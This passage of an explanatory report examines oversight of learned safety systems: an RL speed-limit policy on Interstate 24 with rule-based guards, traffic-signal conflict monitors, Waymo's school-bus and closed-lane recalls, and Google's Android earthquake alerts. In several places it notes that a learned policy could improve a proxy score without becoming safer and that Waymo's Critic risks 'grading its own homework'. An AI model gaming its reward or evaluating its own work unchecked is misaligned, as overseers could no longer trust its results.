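The software starts at F and applies the first two rules to each sign before moving back to the previous one. At F, speed matching lowers the policy's 70 to 60, and the legal maximum then lowers it to 55. At E, the policy's limit is 30, but traffic is moving at 34 mph, so the limit rises to 40, which caps D at 50. C keeps its 30, which caps B at 40 and A at 50. Finally, the 50 at D is higher than the 30 before it and the 40 after it, so it falls to 40.

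The last correction leaves D with a limit of 40 mph although traffic there is moving at 47 mph. One guard has slightly worsened the match between limit and traffic speed that another was meant to protect, so the guards need testing together as well as one at a time.

### What the 98% figure measures

Between 8 March and 8 September 2024, the system made 34 million decisions, and up to 98% of them reached the signs without a guard changing them.

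That share excludes signs with a lower legal maximum. The policy treats all signs alike, so in light traffic it often chooses 70 mph where the law allows only 55 or 65. With those signs included, the share falls to 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. The calculation also counts choices made after action masking as the policy's own, so the step limit never counts as an intervention.

Much of the time, the right speed limit is easy to choose. But in the eastbound rush hour, Zhang and colleagues found that guards changed about one decision in seven, even excluding signs with a lower maximum. The guards therefore intervened more often when a poor limit was more likely to matter.

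The 98% figure measures how often the policy agreed with the rules. A program that showed 70 mph on an empty road all night would score 100% but prevent no crashes. A high score does mean that the guards did not constantly overrule the policy, so the results on the road mostly reflect what it learned.

### Faster and more accurate warnings

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the signs warned drivers when they should. If a vehicle's speed fell below 30 mph between two signs, the sign it had just passed should have shown 30. The researchers used 276 cameras along about four miles of the road to reconstruct typical journeys on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The learned policy gave the correct warning 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the older program, which ran in parallel on the same radar data. False warnings were rare with both, at 1.6% and 1.7%.

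The policy's score rose to 98.0% when the researchers judged it with radar data instead of camera data. The radar, which also supplies the policy's input, averages out short slowdowns, so the radar-based test missed many of the warnings the policy should have given. Much of the shortfall seems to come from the radar, because the same policy would have scored 94.0% with camera data as input.

The policy also responded to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, compared with just over two minutes for the older program. The traffic control centre typically took more than nine minutes to log the congestion. Some of its staff now check the cameras when the signs change unexpectedly.

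### The evidence on crashes

The signs were switched on in June 2023, and the most widely quoted crash figures compare the year before with the year after. At times when the signs showed reduced limits, or would have shown them in the earlier year, crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, or 14%. At other times, crashes rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month, or 12%. Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier one, fell by half.

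Older rules controlled the signs for more than eight of the twelve months, so these results do not isolate the learned policy's effect. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) nevertheless puts the 14% fall in its headline. Zhang and colleagues report a 26% reduction in their abstract, apparently by adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. Total crashes hardly changed, at 42.0 a month before and 42.3 after. However, traffic grew 6.6%, and crashes on two nearby highways rose about 9% and 19%, so the signs may have prevented an increase.

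The state's report also breaks the results down by phase, which gives a better view of the learned policy. It compares each phase with the average for the same months in earlier years.

| Period | What set the limits | Primary crashes | Rear-end crashes | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | Original sign software | −18% | −17% | 6 → 4 |
| September 2023 to February 2024 | New software with hand-written rules | −1% | 0% | 14 → 17 |
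| March to December 2024 | Learned policy | −16% | −23% | 27 → 30 |

Rear-end crashes fell under the learned policy, which is encouraging because queue warnings should prevent this kind of crash. But crashes fell almost as much in the first summer, before the policy was in control, so other factors clearly affected the numbers. Serious-injury crashes rose by three, which could easily be chance.

Crash records are also incomplete. Over about five months, roadside cameras detected many crashes that nobody had recorded. The control centre's database contained only 56% of the crashes on camera, and the police-report database contained 45%. If staff have become better at noticing crashes since the signs were installed, comparisons based on the control centre's records could understate their benefit.

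*Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) uses other highways around Nashville to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the signs. Over two years, rear-end crashes were 14.0% below that estimate and minor-injury crashes were 10.4% below. This method is stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but the results reflect everything the signs did from June 2023, including closing lanes. The result for serious injuries is unclear. Gu and Han report a fall of 18.1%, but their table lists 34 such crashes against a prediction of 29.3. A fall of 18.1% would mean 24 crashes, so one of the figures must be wrong.

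They also found that rush-hour congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer than before. They attribute this mainly to the signs' cautious settings, though traffic also grew.

The state estimated that the wider highway project would return almost $5 for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han estimated $1.13. The state's figure was higher partly because it counted one prevented death a year, valued at $13.2 million. Gu and Han left deaths out because there were too few to support a conclusion. They also assumed a shorter useful life and gave less weight to future benefits.

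### Drivers who ignore the signs

Gu and Han measured compliance during rush hours between September 2023 and April 2024, mostly before the learned policy took over. Compliance was highest in the slow lane and lowest in the fast lane, especially among morning drivers heading into Nashville. Even the high figures may overstate how many drivers obey the signs. The signs are supposed to follow the speed of traffic, so a driver stuck in a queue counts as compliant without having looked at them.

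Gu and Han recommend targeted policing or speed cameras during congestion, and warn that the signs will become less effective if commuters get used to ignoring them. That would also be a form of distribution shift, because drivers would no longer respond as they did when the researchers tested the policy. Retraining might help the policy adapt to the new behaviour, but it could not make drivers obey the signs.

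### Whether the policy is still learning

The policy that sets the speed limits on Interstate 24 probably does not change between releases. Zhang and colleagues describe a policy that learned in a simulator and an operating process in which people test each new version before release. No published account describes retraining on data from the road. The Tennessee Department of Transportation wrote in July 2025 that its system "is now learning from real-world scenarios", but it may have been referring to engineers' improvements or to its plans for the wider system, which is meant to learn from the decisions of control-centre staff.

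Learning directly from crashes would be very slow. The system makes nearly six million decisions a month on a road with roughly 42 recorded crashes, and most of those crashes have causes that no speed sign can influence. A policy that learned on the road would need to be scored on something that can be measured more often, such as differences in speed between vehicles. Training might then improve the score without making the road safer.

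The system made about 70 million decisions in its first year, according to CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*. The state's July 2025 report lists the system as being in full-time use. The federal summary from July 2026 mentions no shutdown but includes no newer operating data.

### Traffic signals have an independent monitor

A wrong number on a speed sign is usually a modest hazard, because drivers can still see the traffic around them. Errors in traffic signals are more dangerous, because two conflicting green lights can cause a collision within seconds.

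American traffic signal cabinets contain a conflict monitor, a separate device that measures the voltage reaching the lamps. A technician sets it up with a list of traffic movements that can safely have a green light at the same time. If the monitor detects any other combination of greens for about half a second, it disconnects the normal controller and makes the lights flash, usually until a technician resets it. It works the same way whether the fault comes from a learned policy, a programming error or a damaged wire.

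The conflict monitor provides stronger protection than the guards on I-24 because it checks what the lamps are actually doing. The I-24 guards are software that checks the numbers before they are displayed.

But a conflict monitor can't tell whether the timing is sensible. A learned policy could leave a side street on red for ten minutes without triggering it. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* addresses this kind of problem during training. It adds three constraints, called GreenTime, GreenSkip and PhaseSkip, which, as their names suggest, concern how long lights stay green and how often the program skips a turn. Methods of this type usually train the policy to maximise

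reward − λ × (measured violations − permitted violations)

The weight λ rises when there are too many violations, which increases the penalty for further violations. In tests on three sets of real traffic data, the method satisfied the constraints better than the alternatives. However, a penalty like this normally limits violations only on average and does not rule out a bad decision at a particular moment. Enforcing an absolute rule, such as a minimum green time, still requires a mask or a safety guard.

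### What still keeps learning off live streets

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) identifies several reasons why learned traffic signals are not ready for ordinary junctions. Many studies test a policy on the same traffic it trained on. Many also simplify the sequence of lights, or compare the policy only with fixed timings, although many real signals already respond to waiting cars. Training is also slow because it can require thousands of simulated runs.

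Their own policy chooses among eight safe pairs of movements, and a mask removes any pair that the signal cannot switch to at that moment. The score depends only on delay:

reward = −(sum of every vehicle's delay ÷ maximum expected delay)

This score does not penalise dangerous choices, so safety comes from the mask and the fixed timing rules. In simulation, the policy reduced average delay by 11 to 32%, depending on the movement, compared with a well-tuned signal that responds to waiting cars.

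A policy trained on one traffic pattern handled similar patterns but did worse when traffic was very different, as it might be after a concert or when a nearby road closes. Training on varied patterns largely solved this, and the resulting policy outperformed the ordinary signal even on very different traffic that was not part of its training. This is an argument for broader training before release, which avoids experimenting on drivers.

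The test junction was imaginary, with no right turns. The simulator also recorded the time lost by every vehicle. A real junction would need good cameras or connected cars to estimate this. If the sensors missed cyclists, a policy trained to reduce delay would not be rewarded for shortening their wait.

Learning on a live street would raise another problem, because trial and error involves trying some signal timings that turn out badly. A conflict monitor would prevent conflicting greens, but it wouldn't stop a queue from blocking an ambulance. A parallel test avoids that risk but reveals less about signals than about speed signs, because once the new policy would have given a different street the green light, the real queues no longer match those its decisions would have produced. Engineers would then need to use a simulation to estimate what would have happened next, or run a closely watched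 trial at a few junctions.

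## Waymo's driverless cars and repeated software corrections

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, collects recordings from its cars, retrains its software centrally and sends each new release to the fleet. In 2025 and 2026, its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo corrected the software for both faults, but more incidents of each kind followed.

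### From a recorded trip to a new release

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two ways in which its driving policy learns. One takes place entirely in simulation, where the policy practises by reinforcement learning. The other starts on the road:

1. A model called the Critic searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same situations and trains the policy on it.
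3. The new policy drives in a simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
4. Waymo decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. If it is, the fleet receives the new release.

Software also labels much of the data, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Much of the learning is therefore unsupervised in the sense used here, but people still control releases. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how engineers and safety staff weigh test results together and delay a change if they can't establish that it is ready.

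The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. On the road, a separate validation layer checks each path the policy proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop", but it is also based on AI, so it may misread a scene, unlike the conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet.

The Critic has a similar weakness. Waymo built it on the same underlying model as the driving policy and the simulator, so all three may fail in the same situations. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the policy risks "grading its own homework".

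A car that learned on its own could adapt to its local streets without waiting for a software release. But if its score depended only on collisions and journey time, and it edged past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, it would become more likely to do the same again, and the company might never find out. After a few months, every car would drive differently, and engineers who found a fault in one could not easily tell which others shared it. Because Waymo releases its software centrally, it could trace its school-bus fault to one release and identify all 3,067 cars that might have it.

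### Why cars drove past stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo explained how this feature conflicted with the school bus rule. NHTSA published the filing as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

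A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and drove it on to make room. Waymo did not specify whether the change came from retraining or a redesign by engineers. In either case, the fault arose from the interaction between a new component and an old feature, so testing either one alone could have missed it.

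A test that counts only collisions could also have missed the problem. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs a candidate release through simulated scenarios and adds up the collisions and serious injuries. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone would do well on this test. Waymo has other checks, but the August release passed them.

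The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee ordered a correction outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it on all the cars between 5 and 17 November. By then Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, but no collisions.

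The process took eight weeks from the first known incident. In its account, Waymo does not mention returning to the previous software version, although the fault first appeared with the August release. Doing so might have been quicker, but it would also have undone any improvements in that release.

### Violations continued in Austin

The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, had documented 19 violations by late November 2025. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded another six.

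TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district's lawyer counted five violations after a letter from Waymo dated 5 November. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, because the correction did not reach every car until 17 November.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when students were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had done so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In December, Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The company considered its correction sufficient.

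Waymo also gathered data with the school district to improve how its cars handled buses. But Education Week (2026) reported that violations continued after the recall, and that by 23 January 2026 the district had documented 23.

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in the preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. Four human drivers had passed the bus by the time the assistant replied "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and another human driver followed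 it.

The software had correctly stopped the car, but a person's wrong answer led the car to move forward. The November correction could not have prevented this, because it addressed the software wrongly classifying the car as blocking the bus. A human check helps only if the person can see the situation clearly and has time to judge it.

Waymo told reporters that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This suggests that the cars have improved, although the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to record the violation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 cars to find out whether the correction had been adequate. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, Claims Journal reports.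 NHTSA has not yet concluded that the correction failed.

### Two rounds of closed freeway lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when its cars entered freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs for closed ramps. The other seven were all on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo concluded that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

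The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the next day. NHTSA (2026) accepted a recall in June while the correction was still under development. Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more.

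The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately holding back freeway traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV did so because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. The ban applies to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's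 *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The company filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars, which appears to be the whole fleet. By 30 November they had reached different stages:

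| Fault | Incidents or behaviour | State of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents from 1 October to 9 November, with no collisions or injuries | Waymo was still developing one and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime |
| Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | Cars could move again when they should have waited | Waymo had corrected the software before filing the recall |

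Waymo had taken a similar approach to flooded roads in the spring. NHTSA (2026) lists changes to the cars' operations on 20 April as an interim remedy. Keeping cars away from a hazard is crude and reduces service for passengers, but it can work before engineers have found the cause.

### A good average can hide a repeated fault

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026). The school-bus and freeway incidents do not contradict this result.

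One reason is that the figure counts only crashes that injure someone. It does not change when a car illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone, however often this happens.

An average can also hide a high risk in an uncommon situation. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers have 100 injury crashes, one of them near a stopped school bus, and Waymo's cars have 18, five of them near a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars would then have 82% fewer injury crashes overall but five times as many near stopped school buses. These numbers are invented, apart from the 82%, and no published evidence shows that Waymo's cars hit more children near buses than human drivers do.

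To measure the specific risk, researchers would need to know how often the cars meet a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the fleet drove about two million miles a week in October 2025. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the August release therefore come to roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles were nowhere near a school bus, so a rate per encounter would be much more useful. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

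Results from 270 million miles also combine many software versions, so a fault that lasts eight weeks has little effect on the total. Because the cars share their software, their mistakes can cluster, as when seven Waymo cars drove between the cones on a single day in May. Sharing software also means that a good correction can reach thousands of cars within two weeks. Human drivers make mistakes too, as the five who passed the Austin bus did, but correcting one driver does nothing for the others.

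The comparison with people also depends on finding human drivers who use similar roads at similar times, and on estimating how many minor crashes those drivers never report. Waymo did the analysis itself, so independent researchers need the underlying data to check these choices.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are much rarer than injuries. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than human drivers'. The 82% reduction in injury crashes therefore doesn't establish a similar reduction in deaths.

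Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to relying on averages at all. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he argues that a car should not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in a way that would be negligent if a person did it, even if it crashes less often overall. The book predates Waymo's analysis, but passing a stopped school bus raises both concerns.

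### Who could stop the cars

Waymo could act fastest because it owns the cars and can change where they drive. It used that power very differently in the two cases.

| Who | What they could do | What they did, and how quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Field Safety Committee | Restrict driving or order a correction | Restricted freeway driving one day after the seven entries in May 2026; ordered the school-bus correction 38 days after the first known incident |
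| Waymo's Safety Board | Decide on a recall | Decided 71 days after the first known school-bus incident, and 20 days after the May freeway restriction |
| Remote assistant | Answer a waiting car's question | Gave the wrong answer while the bus was still loading |
| Austin school district | Record violations and ask Waymo to stop | Asked by 24 November 2025; Waymo refused |
| NHTSA | Investigate, demand records and order a recall | Opened an investigation 25 days after the first known incident; questioned the correction almost a year after Waymo installed it |
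| NTSB | Investigate and recommend changes | Opened an investigation on 23 January 2026 |
| California DMV | Restrict or withdraw permits | Barred the cars from freeways two days after the three entries on 9 November 2026 |

The Austin district had some of the best evidence but no power to stop the cars. California's DMV had that power because Waymo needs its permits to operate, and the DMV did not have to identify the software fault first. But it acted only after eleven incidents in less than six weeks, in addition to those in the spring.

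Waymo was also slower to restrict service near schools than on freeways. One explanation is that freeway driving is easy to suspend, because passengers can still travel by ordinary streets. Stopping service at the start and end of the school day would have affected many more trips, although the district had asked for a pause of only a few hours a day.

### Rules for software updates and reports from the road

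Waymo can update its cars' software without prior approval from American regulators. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA steps in when it suspects a defect.

A software recall therefore often comes after the correction has been installed, and the word is slightly misleading because no car has to go back to a garage. Waymo finished installing the school-bus correction two weeks before its Safety Board decided on the recall. The recall added a public explanation of the fault, a list of dates and a remedy that NHTSA could later examine. The regulator also asked for every related design change since March 2020 and any planned for the next 120 days. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

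A separate federal order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). But illegally passing a school bus without crashing can fall outside the reporting requirement, and NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation because of a media report.

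Many countries outside the United States use UN vehicle regulations, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, extends this control to software. A manufacturer must have an approved process for managing updates and keep track of the versions its vehicles run. It must also assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved, in which case it may need a new or extended approval. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly, as Waymo's August release did.

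A newer UN text, approved in draft by the responsible working party in January 2026, deals with automated driving itself. Under the draft, a manufacturer would need a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer would also have to monitor its vehicles on the road and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

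Advance approval might not have caught the school-bus fault, because an authority would have relied partly on the same kinds of tests that Waymo used. Regular reports from the road could have helped more if they included traffic violations as well as crashes. Austin's bus cameras recorded such violations within weeks of the release.

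## Earthquake alerts from Google's phone network and the US ShakeAlert system

Earthquake early warning systems detect an earthquake that has already begun and alert people farther away before the strongest shaking reaches them. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses the motion sensors in ordinary phones, while ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates on the West Coast, uses seismometers. Both systems must send alerts within seconds, so nobody can approve them first. A late, missing or false alert has done most of its harm before anyone can look into it, whereas Waymo could at least keep its cars off freeways while engineers worked on a correction.

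### From the first waves to an alert

An earthquake sends out P waves, which travel through the upper crust at roughly 6 km per second and usually do little damage. The S waves that follow are slower, at about 3.5 km per second, and much more destructive. Phone and internet signals are far faster than either, which makes a warning possible. It takes four steps:

1. **Detect the first waves.** A sensor near the source picks up a sudden movement that may be a P wave.
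2. **Separate them from noise.** Lorries, thunder and faulty equipment can produce similar signals, so software examines the shape of the signal and checks whether other sensors nearby have picked it up too.
3. **Estimate size and place.** The arrival times at different sensors give the location, and the first few seconds of movement give a rough magnitude.
4. **Send the alert.** Software predicts how strongly the ground will shake in each area and alerts the areas where the prediction exceeds a set level.

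For a shallow earthquake, and ignoring delays in delivery:

warning time in seconds ≈ (distance in km ÷ 3.5) − seconds taken to issue the alert

If the alert goes out eight seconds after the earthquake starts, people 100 km away get about 21 seconds of warning. Anyone within 28 km gets none, although the shaking there is often the worst.

The third step is the hardest because a powerful earthquake looks much like a weak one at first. It takes longer to reach its full size, as the break keeps spreading along the fault. Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* describes a study of this problem led by Sarah Minson, a USGS seismologist. In a hypothetical example, early alerts gave people up to 48 seconds to prepare for shaking that might turn out to be light, while waiting until the size was clearer left them eight seconds.

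Richard Allen, a seismologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that a few seconds' warning could more than halve the number of people hurt in an earthquake. He said falling objects were involved in more than half of the injuries in past earthquakes.

### Few examples of the earthquakes that matter most

Seismologists describe how often earthquakes of different sizes occur with a simple formula:

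log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or above, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. Earthquakes therefore become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. For every thousand that reach magnitude 5, about one reaches magnitude 8.

A neural network trained on past recordings has very few examples of the largest earthquakes to learn from, however long the archive. *Improving Earthquake Monitoring with Deep Learning* (USGS, 2021) describes three models trained on about 1.3 million wave arrivals from 136,716 earthquakes, a dataset in which large earthquakes were still underrepresented. The models worked best on common, smaller earthquakes, and USGS suggested that older detection methods might remain better for the rare large ones.

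In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) tested EPIC, one of ShakeAlert's detection programs, by replaying recordings of the two large earthquakes that struck Türkiye in February 2023. They point out that early warning could help most in large earthquakes near big cities, but that such events are so rare that its likely performance remains uncertain. The replay adds only two earthquakes to the evidence.

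### How Android phones detect earthquakes

Every Android phone contains an accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains how Google uses it to detect earthquakes. When a phone that is lying still detects what may be a P wave, it sends a signal and its approximate location to a server. The server compares signals from many phones to determine whether an earthquake is happening and to estimate its location and magnitude. The method needs a great many phones because a single phone is a poor seismometer.

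Users may receive either of two alerts. "BeAware" warns of light shaking and looks like an ordinary notification. "TakeAction" warns of stronger shaking. It fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm, even if the phone is set to Do Not Disturb.

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), the main scientific account of the system, reports an average of 312 detected earthquakes a month over three years and alerts in 98 countries. By July 2025, Google had sent 790 million alerts for more than 2,000 earthquakes. According to Stogaitis, the number of people with access to any early warning system rose from about 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion, largely because of Android. *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google has since extended the service to more than 200 countries and regions.

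Live Science reports that only three of the 1,279 alerts up to March 2024 were false. Thunderstorms caused two, and the third came from an unrelated mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once. Requiring many phones to detect shaking at the same time guards well against false alerts from a single dropped phone, but a thunderclap or a mass notification can shake thousands of phones together.

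In user feedback, only 36% of people said the alert came before the shaking, while 28% said it came during the shaking and 23% said it came after.

### The missed alerts in Türkiye

At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Türkiye while most people were asleep. A second, magnitude 7.5 earthquake followed later that day. More than 55,000 people died. Google's system detected both earthquakes but badly underestimated their strength.

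Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* gives the successive magnitude estimates, and BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* gives the number of alerts:

| Event | True magnitude | First estimate | Highest estimate | TakeAction alerts | BeAware alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First earthquake | 7.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 469 | About 500,000 |
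| Second earthquake | 7.5 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 8,158 | Just under 4 million |
| First earthquake, rerun with a changed algorithm | 7.8 | – | – | 10 million | 67 million |

Each full step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases roughly 22,000 times as much as a magnitude 4.9. The first estimate came 7.1 seconds after the earthquake began. Some error is understandable that early, but the estimate barely rose as more data arrived.

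Ten million people within 98 miles (158 km) of the epicentre could have received a TakeAction alert, some of them 35 seconds before the shaking. Only that alert would have woken them. It would not have saved everyone, because many victims were in buildings that collapsed and half a minute is little time to wake up and get out.

Phones could have done more in the same earthquake. Earthquake Network, a separate app that people choose to install, monitors shaking while a phone is charging. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that the app could have given some people almost a minute's warning of strong shaking. Google's researchers also attributed the failure to "limitations to the detection algorithms" rather than to the phones.

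The researchers changed the algorithm and reran it on data from the first earthquake. The much better result in the table is good evidence that they fixed that fault, but weaker evidence about how the algorithm will perform in the next large earthquake, because they already knew the right answer. A change that raises low estimates could also exaggerate moderate earthquakes, so a full test would also replay years of smaller events and ordinary noise.

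Google's usual measure of accuracy, the median error, could easily miss this kind of failure. Stogaitis reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. The median is the middle value when the errors are put in order. If 100 estimates were wrong by 0.25 and one was wrong by 2.9, the median would still be 0.25.

### Better results in 2025 and 2026

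When a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck near Istanbul in April 2025, Google's phone network detected it in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million people. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, found that the median warning before weak shaking was 56 seconds. People near the source had less time. The paper reports 90% true positives and 99% precision, so nearly all the alerts were justified. But this earthquake was much smaller than those of 2023.

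Earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela within about a minute of each other on 24 June 2026, according to EMSC's *Mw 7.2 and Mw 7.5 VENEZUELA on June 24th 2026* (2026). The country has no national warning system. Google says 11.4 million people received its alerts beforehand, some up to two minutes ahead, according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026).

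Mostafa Mousavi, who works on the system at Google and is also at Harvard, describes the public reaction in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026). In some videos, the alert sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking starts. That is direct evidence that some people had time to act, and a great improvement on 2023.

The magnitude estimates may still have been low. The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) describes screenshots of an alert that put the magnitude at 6.2 and the earthquake about 212 miles away. The system revises its estimate as data arrive, so the figure may have risen afterwards. But an alert based on a magnitude of 6.2 would cover a smaller area than one based on 7.2.

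By 3 July, EMSC had recorded at least 2,295 deaths and more than 11,000 injuries. The videos can't show how many of these people had received a TakeAction alert in time, because people who got no warning had little to film. Google's survey has the same gap because, as Mousavi notes, it reaches only people who received an alert. He says his team also studies social media to learn what happened to those who didn't.

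### Who outside Google can check the system

Seismologists can compare Google's published estimates with official networks' measurements, and reporters can ask people what alerts they received. BBC reporters searched for several months for someone in Türkiye who had received a TakeAction alert before the first earthquake, and found nobody. Google said in 2023 that the system "performed well", but the detailed figures came out more than two years after the earthquake.

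Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC that she was "really frustrated that it took so long". During those two years, governments deciding whether to pay for their own warning systems did not know how badly Google's had failed.

Access to the data is also a problem. TechSpot reports that Google's proprietary algorithms and the privacy of phone users limit outside scrutiny. People connected to Google also hold much of the expert knowledge about the system. Richard Allen, who co-led the 2025 study, directs the Berkeley Seismological Laboratory and is a visiting researcher at Google, according to Physics World. Mousavi also has two roles. These ties don't make their results wrong, but someone with no stake in the system should be able to reproduce them.

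Google calls its alerts a supplement to national systems. The Alaska Earthquake Center makes the same distinction, and notes that the alerts reach only Android phones with the right settings turned on. Countries like Venezuela, however, have no national system for the alerts to supplement. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worries that some governments will decide they don't need to build a system because Google has one.

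Google could let outsiders check its earthquake alerts without revealing anyone's movements. For every large earthquake, including those its system missed, it could publish the time of each magnitude estimate, the area alerted and the number of alerts of each type. Seismologists could then compare these with official records within days. ShakeAlert already publishes a summary after its alerts, including the one it sent for an earthquake that did not occur.

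### The false alert in Nevada

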